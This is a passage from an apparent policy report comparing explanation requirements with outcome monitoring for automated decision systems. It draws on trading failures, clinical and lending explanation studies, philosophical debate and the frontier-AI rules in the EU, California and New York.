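Many individual shares had no such protection. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The investigation led the SEC to introduce price limits for individual shares.

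The investigation was slow partly because the stock market had no shared record of orders. Its 2010 report was also incomplete. It did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the US authorities charged in April 2015 with spoofing the same futures market and contributing to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but researchers still disagree about how much he contributed.

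### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, a Knight technician failed to install new order-routing software on one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still present on the eighth server. That function was supposed to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled, but an earlier code change had disconnected the counter that tracked this. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept sending child orders even after the parent orders were filled. Knight bought or sold 397 million shares in over four million trades.

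Even if the CFTC's plan had applied to the stock market, an inspector who read the new software would have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault came from installing it on only seven of eight servers. A complete record of the code running on each machine might have revealed the problem, but only to someone who checked it before the market opened.

A $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares could have saved Knight, but nobody had connected it to the system that sent the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error on the router, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

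Knight's staff saw soon after trading began that something was wrong, but they didn't know why. They guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function there as well. Understanding the code would have helped a great deal then, but a hard limit on the account would have helped sooner, without anyone having to know the cause. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule.

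### Citigroup's basket in 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the figure into the field for the number of units instead of the one for value, creating an order for $444 billion.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, or 57%. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which began selling it in slices. The trader had seen a pop-up with 711 warnings but could dismiss it without scrolling through them all. No hard block rejected the whole basket. The trader noticed and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later, after the algorithm had sold shares worth $1.4 billion, about 24 times what the trader had intended. Share prices fell sharply but briefly, most of all in Sweden and its neighbours.

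In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined it £33.9 million. BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined a Citigroup subsidiary in Frankfurt nearly €13 million the same year. The British regulators criticised the lack of a hard block and found that the bank's real-time monitoring had escalated alerts too slowly.

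The algorithm worked as designed, so no explanation of it would have prevented this mistake. A $1 billion cap on any basket would have stopped the order before any shares were sold, while still allowing orders 17 times the intended size.

The crash led ESMA and national supervisors to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had them, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). The FCA's review was more favourable, finding that all ten British firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Both findings can be right because the FCA looked at a few specialist firms that trade for themselves, while ESMA's exercise covered investment firms more broadly. ESMA's advice on hard blocks and parent orders closely matches the problems in the Citigroup case.

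### Why watching was not enough

Outcome monitoring ought to work better in trading than almost anywhere else, because the results appear within seconds and are measured in money. At Knight and Citigroup, however, people did not act in time on warnings from the firms' own systems. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because a computer applied it without waiting for anyone to interpret the figures. Citigroup's hard blocks likewise stopped more than half of the mistaken order immediately, but the rest kept trading until the trader intervened.

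Reconstructing an event afterwards could not help anyone on the day, but regulators learned from it which limit had been missing. For this they needed a different kind of explanation from the one the CFTC had proposed to collect. The most useful facts were a 9% selling rule, an eighth server and a number in the wrong field. Investigators could establish each of them from records and interviews, without a standing right to read everyone's code.

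Three famous failures are a biased sample, however, because orders blocked by a limit rarely make the news. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often limits prevent a crash or stop a legitimate trade. ESMA now expects firms to count how often each control is triggered and to use the figures when they review their limits, but it does not ask them to publish the figures.

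## Experiments on whether explanations help the people who get them

Experiments suggest that explanations sometimes help the people who get them, so regulators may have given up something useful by weakening the duty to provide them. Clinicians who see an explanation sometimes make better use of good advice, but they don't reliably notice bad advice. The best tools for explaining lending models can identify factors that mattered to a refusal, though their suggestions for getting approved often fail. Hardly anyone has tested whether refused applicants can use reasons to correct mistakes or contest decisions.

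### Clinicians given good and bad advice

In the best-known experiment, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

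Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six came from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. At random, about half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The predictions changed it as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
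|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the explanations did expose the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

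This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the explanations may have undone more than half of the damage. The study also tested only one kind of explanation, a highlighted patch showing which part of the image influenced the model. The clinician still has to work out what the model detected there and whether it is relevant.

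### Better explanations or more persuasive ones

Other studies of highlighted images have also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with a model's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a highlighted image. The increase from adding the image was not statistically significant.

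Explanations in a doctor's own vocabulary may work better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that names the features dermatologists look for in a mole and shows where they are. The 76 dermatologists in the study averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain predictions and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. However, they always saw the explanations in a second round that reused the same 16 images, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again.

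The wider literature is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, though in two others an explanation of wrong advice lowered their trust. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

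One study found that explaining a particular patient's result improved performance more than describing the model in general terms. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the label ONC is removing from health record software did little for doctors treating patients, because it described tools only in general terms. The study doesn't show whether the label helped the hospital staff who choose software.

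An explanation can improve average accuracy simply by being persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model's help. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study also examined what happened when the physician and the model had different answers:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
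|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps her own answer | 92% | 35% |

Suppose a doctor and the model disagree in 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. If the model is right in 80 cases, then at these rates the doctor would reach about 69 correct final answers with supporting citations and 46 without. If the model is right in only 40, she would reach about 52 with citations and 69 without. The citations help only if the model is right in more than about 57% of the disagreements, and a doctor can't tell whether it is from reading the citations.

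The doctors themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have called it supportive because the advice had already convinced them. The true effect of citations is probably smaller than measured. Still, the figures fit poorly with the fourth Cures Act criterion, which is based on the assumption that doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation won't rely primarily on the software.

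A persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates trust that the system doesn't deserve, which *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". Some studies can't detect this problem. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice, so anything that made people more likely to follow advice would have looked like an improvement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring whether people recover from a system's errors, not just how much they trust it.

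### When the methods disagree

People in these experiments may have failed to use correct explanations. Explanations can also describe the model inaccurately, which is a more basic problem for the firms and supervisors who rely on them.

Different methods often explain the same decision differently, which is a warning sign. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attribution at work, and 21 had often seen this happen. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

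To measure disagreement, the researchers took the top *k* factors from each of two methods and calculated the share that appeared in both lists:

agreement = (number of factors in both lists) / *k*

Suppose one method lists debt, income, late payments and recent inquiries, in that order, and another lists debt, age of accounts, income and length of employment. They share two factors out of four, so their agreement is 0.5. A stricter measure counts only factors in the same position, and since only debt matches, it gives 0.25.

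Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several kinds of model and data. The methods generally disagreed more on data with more inputs, and at least as much on neural networks as on a simple statistical model. They disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs than on criminal defendants with seven. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, however, two of the methods shared about 95% of the top image regions.

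Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure somewhat different things. Some measure how the score would respond to a tiny change in an input, while the Shapley value compares the applicant with a reference person. But a lender has to choose one set of reasons, and few practitioners had a principled way to do so. In a second study, 86% of the answers about how to resolve a disagreement were either rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing. Someone who wants to hide what a model does can also make such methods produce misleading explanations.

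### Testing the tools sold to lenders

The most thorough test in lending came from the non-profit research centre FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) built several credit models from real credit bureau records and picked 3,000 applicants whom one of the models would refuse. Five companies that sell explanation tools then named four factors behind each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools.

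Nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model's decision, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named factors. If those factors account for the refusal, the model should refuse the look-alike as well. In the second, they changed the four factors, in the applicant's favour where possible, and checked whether the model now approved her. The averages for the complex models were:

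| How the tool chose the four factors | Look-alikes the model would approve | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values counting against the applicant | 4% | 13% |
| LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near her case | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The first group of tools did well, while LIME was barely better than chance on these models. How a lender uses a method also matters. Some tools ranked factors by the size of their Shapley values and ignored the direction, so they could list a factor that had helped the applicant. The worst of these found look-alikes whom the model would approve 24% of the time.

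The look-alike test is easier to pass than it seems. People who match on four credit factors usually resemble each other on many related ones, so a tool can pass by naming a factor closely related to the input that mattered. This may be why the good tools did so well on this test, even though changing the four factors they named got only 13% of applicants approved.

For complex models, even the good tools shared on average 1.8 of their four factors with one another. This rose to about 2.3 when the researchers grouped similar factors, such as different measures of late payment. Two lenders with the same model and equally good tools could therefore give the same applicant noticeably different reasons. The study didn't test the phrases that lenders put in their notices, where more information can get lost.

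These results support the CFPB's withdrawn advice that lenders should validate their explanation methods, because they show that validation is possible and separates good tools from bad ones. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) found that no tool was best at every task, so a lender would have to test a tool for each use.

Explanations were less useful for reducing disparities between groups. When engineers identified the inputs that contributed most to a gap in approval rates and removed or adjusted them, accuracy fell and the gap hardly changed. Automated searches through many alternative models found fairer ones with a smaller loss of accuracy, without requiring an explanation of the original model.

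### What a refused applicant can do with a reason

Applicants often want to know how to get approved next time. Blattner and colleagues asked the companies for changes that would get each of the 3,000 applicants approved within a year, ideally no more than four per person. For a simple model with 44 inputs, the proposed changes worked for 80% of applicants on average. For one of the complex models, they worked for 36%, even though some tools proposed more than four changes. The most successful tool got 98% approved but proposed an average of 235 changes per person, while the least successful kept to four changes and got 7% approved.

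Many of the proposed changes were also unrealistic. For the complex models, between a quarter and almost half were bigger than any that real borrowers had made in a year. Some applicants were so far from approval that no short list of changes could have helped them, so the results would probably be better for people who narrowly missed approval. The study was a simulation, and no applicant tried to follow the advice.

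Reasons for a refusal are a poor substitute for advice on how to get approved. For about 35% of applicants, none of the factors behind the refusal appeared in the proposed route to approval. More detail could also mislead people. FinRegLab gives the example of a model that treats late mortgage payments as a worse sign when the mortgage is large. If the notice mentioned both the late payments and the size of the mortgage, a borrower might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

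No experiment seems to have followed refused borrowers to see whether specific reasons help them find errors or overturn decisions. The court disputes that Stewart collected can't show whether they do, because people with strong cases were more likely to obtain evidence. A proper test would need a lender's help. Suppose 2% of refused applicants have a serious mistake on their files, and a more specific notice doubles the share of them who find it, from 20% to 40%. If a lender sent each version to 5,000 refused applicants, about 20 would find a mistake with the vaguer notice and 40 with the specific one. That difference is large enough to detect, but a laboratory study with 100 volunteers would be too small to detect it.

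Studies that ask people for their opinions are easier to run. In one from the imaging review, 118 people without medical training rated different explanations of a model's output. They rated counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, above two other kinds for understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is encouraging, but people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them find a mistake.

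People can be satisfied even with an explanation that contains no information. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% if the person said "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing to the request. For 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none. Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that meaningless explanations of a nutrition app's advice led to about as much trust as real ones, though they tested only 30 people.

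A refused loan is more like the 20-page request, since people have good cause to read the reason carefully. But they may not be able to tell a real reason from an empty one, because they can't see the model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a design that could help test this. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions without telling the clinicians, so that the explanation looked normal but meant nothing. A lender can't lawfully send borrowers false reasons, but researchers could run the same test with mock applications.

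### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining complicated ones after the fact. Her main argument is that any explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would be the model itself. Readable models avoid this problem because nobody has to approximate them. She also argued that, for data in tables such as credit records, readable models are often about as accurate as complicated ones.

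The lending study gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a lender loses by using a simple model instead of a complex one. Given one person who will default and one who will repay, the simple 44-input model rated the defaulter as the bigger risk 82.0% of the time, and the best complex model did so 87.1% of the time. That 5.1-point difference is substantial for a bank with a million customers.

A better readable model might narrow the gap. One company built a model with only 20 inputs, fewer than half as many as the simple model, using a method designed to make it easier to interpret. The report doesn't match results to companies, but the worst of the six company models scored 84.4%, so this one closed at least nearly half of the gap. The credit bureau had also withheld the names of some inputs, which made it harder for engineers to apply their knowledge of lending and may have hurt carefully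 designed simple models the most.

Chanda and colleagues' melanoma model was about as accurate as a standard neural network on images from outside sources (76.9% against 77.1%). It names features that a dermatologist can check, but it is only partly readable because a neural network still finds those features in the image, and the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis. A short table of points is not yet a realistic alternative to a neural network for reading scans.

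If an applicant's file includes a stranger's debt, a readable model would help her more than a better attribution method would. With a short published table, like the twelve criteria that SCHUFA has announced, she could calculate her own score and see that it didn't match the one she was given. She wouldn't need the lender's notice to find the error.

Readable models don't guarantee that people will catch mistakes, however. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who used supposedly interpretable models became less able to detect and correct the models' errors. Those participants were judging predictions about something other than themselves, whereas an applicant who checks her own file already knows whether a debt listed there is hers.

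## The case for judging systems by outcomes

If people can't reliably use explanations to catch a system's mistakes, regulators could stop asking for explanations and demand proof that the system works. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it works. London argues that trials justify these treatments, and that a theory of the mechanism is useful but not required.

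Relying on theories has also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this belief was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

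A structural engineer can explain why an arch will hold because engineers understand the forces on it almost completely. Medicine has few theories that complete. London adds that an experienced doctor's judgment is often opaque too, and that a program's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than a doctor's. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because people can understand how it works, some patients will be harmed by errors that the more accurate model would have avoided.

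London proposes that regulators limit each opaque system to tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. Trials would compare the system with current practice on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits would continue after release. The argument relies on testing and limits set before release as much as on monitoring outcomes.

### The charge of false comfort

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) criticize explanations more directly in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. A post-hoc explanation often comes from a simpler imitation of the model, and the reasons it gives a doctor for a prediction may not be the actual ones. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because the doctor feels she understands the model better when she doesn't.

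Babic and colleagues warn that changing a few pixels of an image can produce a very different explanation. Regulators who approved only models that a simpler model could imitate well might exclude the most accurate ones for reading scans or genetic data. The researchers would rather have regulators require clinical trials for some of the riskier devices.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) object to post-hoc explanation but not to models that people can read directly. They argue that a regulator who wants transparency should choose a readable model and openly accept any loss of accuracy.

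A regulator who gave up explanations and relied on results would need six things to be true:

1. Someone can measure the outcomes that matter.
2. The outcomes appear soon enough to act on.
3. Someone can tell which outcomes the system caused.
4. Early failures are small enough to learn from.
5. Institutions owe people good results on average, and nothing more.
6. Someone has the duty and the power to act on the results.

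Driverless cars come fairly close to meeting all six. Hiring software fails several of them.

### Counting outcomes in time

Crashes are easy to count, and most people agree that fewer are better, so driverless cars can be compared with human drivers without explaining why a car braked. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison covering 7.1 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars. Per mile, they had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Insurance claims for injuries were also lower than for human drivers, by 92% over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

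Many decisions have no such measure of outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* describes IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. The city used its scores in deciding whom to fire, but could never see how a dismissed teacher's next class would have done, just as a bank can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A head teacher who fires someone doesn't see how that teacher's next class would have done, and an explanation wouldn't reveal it either. Defenders of outcomes can point this out, but the city would still have no results to judge the model by unless it kept some low-scoring teachers on and followed their classes.

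Judging a system by outcomes also requires enough outcomes to accumulate before the system changes. The safety engineer Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that any update to a driverless car's software, or any change in where it drives, could invalidate its earlier record. Waymo's fleet was covering several million miles a week in early 2026. RAND, a research organisation, put the American rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about four reported injuries in 5 million miles, too few to show whether last week's update made the cars slightly worse.

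When serious outcomes are rare, the usual response is to count something more frequent, such as hard braking or missed loan payments. This works if the frequent event predicts the serious one, which someone must first check against the serious outcomes. Koopman also warns that human drivers' accident rate is hard to determine and that companies have an incentive to choose flattering comparisons.

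### Telling what the system caused

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) discusses a model that researchers fitted to the records of past pneumonia patients. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. In the records, patients with asthma had died less often because doctors knew they were in danger and gave them faster and more intensive care.

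Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die on an ordinary ward, where 10% of other patients die. A test on old records would confirm that the model is accurate. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it would send asthma patients to the ward, and four times as many of them would die.

The researchers noticed the problem by reading a simpler model before anyone was harmed, which is one of the best arguments for explanation. London replies that the model was right about the risk under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different task without testing it first. A trial of the new use would have exposed the danger, but some patients in the trial might have died, when a doctor could have found the same problem in a minute by reading the simpler model.

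Explanation worked here because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. A doctor could not have told whether that was a fault in the data or a discovery. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns nobody expected, and a careful comparison of results with and without the system is a more useful way to judge those patterns than intuition.

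### Harms too rare to count

Monitoring depends on failures happening often enough for someone to notice a pattern. If a harm has never happened, the record still sets an upper bound on how common it could be. If *p* is the chance of harm in each use, the chance of *n* uses without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at least 5% only when *p* is no more than about 3/*n*.

When some surgeons were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the statistical rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If no complications occur in n operations, the true complication rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication can therefore rule out only a rate above about one in ten.

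| Clean uses in a row | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first three rows appear in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and the last in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). If one harm occurs during the run, the requirement in the last row rises from about 300,000 uses to about 474,000.

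The rule assumes that the uses are independent, and they often aren't. If they come in batches of 25 similar cases, with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, the approximate correction that Kaur describes divides the number of uses by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The 300,000 clean uses are then equivalent to about 88,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly one in 29,000.

The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a clean record sets no upper bound on harm under new conditions. If a hospital buys new scanners or the developer refits the model, the count may have to start again.

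Judging driverless cars by road deaths takes much more data. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, according to RAND's *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo reached 200 million miles in February 2026. Its injury record was convincing long before that, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

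One reply is that nobody has to rely on the clean record alone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends combining it with whatever else is known about the risk. After 1,000 clean uses, a new drug that closely resembles a safe one deserves more confidence than a drug of an entirely new kind. This is sensible, but for an AI model the other knowledge would often be an account of how it works. An explanation good enough to rule out certain failures could greatly reduce the number of clean uses needed for the same confidence.

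### Failures too large to learn from

Suppose one system kills one person in every 100 uses, while another has a one-in-a-million chance per use of killing 10,000. Both cause an average of 0.01 deaths per use. After 1,000 uses, the first has killed about ten people, and its operators know there is a problem. There is a 99.9% chance that the second has killed no one.

Monitoring would lead someone to fix or withdraw the first system, but would probably reveal nothing about the second until the disaster. *R-BED* holds that a small expected value never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. That is too strict as a general rule, since every hospital and airline accepts some small chance of killing someone, but it is a good reason not to rely mainly on monitoring to prevent harms on that scale.

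Supporters of judging systems by outcomes can answer that operators should release such systems gradually and restrict what they can do, so that early failures stay small. A bank can start with loans under $1,000, and a broker can cap every order. This approach works, but it relies on preset limits as well as on outcomes.

### What institutions owe people

Vredenburgh's objection would stand even if the results were excellent. People live under institutions they can't realistically avoid, such as employers, lenders and welfare offices. Vredenburgh argues that they need three abilities to deal with these institutions on fair terms:

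- to have a say in the rules
- to plan their lives around the rules
- to challenge mistakes and unfair treatment

Someone who doesn't know the rules can't do any of these things. Vredenburgh therefore defends a right to know, in outline, what the rules are, why the institution thinks they are appropriate, and what people generally have to do to meet them.

One alternative is to give people evidence of unfair treatment instead of an explanation. Vredenburgh responds with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with that score and no lawyer in the family wouldn't have known what it meant. Vredenburgh concludes that people also need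 free expert help, like the caseworkers welfare claimants once had.

People can correct an automated system's mistakes if they know its rule in outline, even without an explanation of their own case. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six, the algorithm would calculate their income as $1,000 a fortnight all year, and treat benefits they had properly claimed while out of work as a debt. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes. If officials had judged the system by how much money it demanded back, they would have counted the errors as success.

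The weakest step in Vredenburgh's argument is the claim that complex algorithms can be explained cheaply. That claim relies partly on the kind of simplified models that Babic and colleagues distrust. The lending tests suggest that lenders can produce accurate explanations, but only if they choose their tools carefully and check them.

Other philosophers doubt that there is any general right to an explanation. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and that judging outcomes is a better way to get what they hoped explanations would provide. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

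The disagreement narrows once the kind of decision is clear. A patient with a suspicious scan mostly wants the right diagnosis, and would be foolish to accept twice as many errors in return for reasons. A person who loses out to someone else under a rule has a different complaint. Babic and colleagues accept this, and say they would want a model that people could understand to allocate scarce dialysis machines, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

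### Why the rules are what they are

Selbst and Barocas think both sides leave something out. People can learn a model's rules from a complete description of it, but not why those are the rules or whether anyone should use them. Selbst and Barocas mention a company whose data showed that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in the job. An applicant rejected for using the standard browser could understand this rule, and the company could prove that it predicts well, but that wouldn't settle whether an employer should choose people that way.

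Many of the decisions that need defending are made before a model exists. Suppose one borrower always pays on time and earns the bank $300 in interest, while another often pays late and earns it $500 in interest and fees. A model designed to avoid missed payments will rank the first borrower higher, and a model designed to maximise profit will rank the second higher. Both models can be accurate, so monitoring each against its own target would show that it was performing well. Feature attribution would list the factors behind each model's scores, but not the bank's choice to maximise profit.

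Selbst and Barocas propose process documentation. Developers would record their goals, the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they faced, and would publish this record in an impact assessment or hand it over in a lawsuit. Selbst and Barocas still consider careful testing essential. Good records can describe a bad decision, so they are most useful to someone who can also see the results.

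### Someone who has to act

An explanation at least goes to someone with a reason to use it, such as an applicant who has been refused. A table of error rates may matter to nobody in particular, so it could go unused. Knight Capital's staff, for example, ignored 97 emails about the fault that nearly ruined the firm.

A regulator can deal with this by deciding in advance what action a given result will trigger. The software in the earlier example finds 92% of the bleeds in a hospital that sees 50 a month. A rule might require the hospital to switch it off after any month in which it misses eight or more. Even at 92% sensitivity, the software would miss that many by chance about once every two years. If its sensitivity fell to 82%, the rule would have a 70% chance of catching the decline in the first month and a 91% chance within two months.

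The rule doesn't require an explanation of the model, and it makes clear when the figures are bad enough to act on. But it does require a radiologist to read every scan to identify any misses, and a manager who would be in trouble for ignoring the rule.

### When results are enough

Outcome monitoring can be enough on its own when failures are frequent enough to count and easy enough to correct, and when results arrive before the system changes. It also needs a fair comparison and someone who must act when failures reach a set level. The people affected must care more about getting the right result than about the rule behind it. A filter that pauses suspicious card payments until the customer confirms them comes close to meeting these conditions. A wrong pause delays the customer by a minute, the customer reports it at once, and most missed frauds show up on the next statement.

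Where one of these conditions fails, monitoring needs something beside it:

| Problem | What to add |
|---|---|
| One failure could be disastrous | Preset limits on what the system can do, and testing before release |
| The harm is too rare to count | Tests that deliberately create the dangerous situation, and preset limits |
| The system changes before results arrive | Testing of every new version |
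| Nobody sees the outcome for people the system rejects | A random sample of exceptions |
| The system applies a rule to someone's claim | Reasons she can dispute, and an appeal |
| People disagree about the system's aim | A record of who chose the aim and why |

The software that looks for bleeding mainly needs testing and monitoring, as long as a radiologist still reads every scan. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. A consumer lending model needs everything in the last four rows, including reasons for the applicant whose file includes a stranger's debt.

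## Explanation and monitoring in the oversight of frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, write programs, answer medical questions and work for hours as agents, taking actions on computers with little supervision. They are harder to check than software that only looks for bleeding in head scans, whose failures a radiologist can count, because nobody can list everything a frontier model might do. Developers also often can't explain why their model did what it did. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have responded mainly by requiring developers to test, document and report.

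### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, were due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

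Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may shape what other countries expect of frontier developers. A talk called *The EU Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, whose drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it.

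California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's.

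| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A root cause analysis after a serious incident | None of a model's behaviour | None of a model's behaviour |
| Pre-release testing | Evaluation of each systemic risk, with outside testers unless the developer justifies doing without | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | Much as in California |
| Preset limit | No release if the risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria | Thresholds in the developer's own framework | Much as in California |
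| Documentation | A safety framework and a report on each model, for the EU's AI Office | A published framework and a report with each new model | Much as in California |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on whether those challenges succeed.

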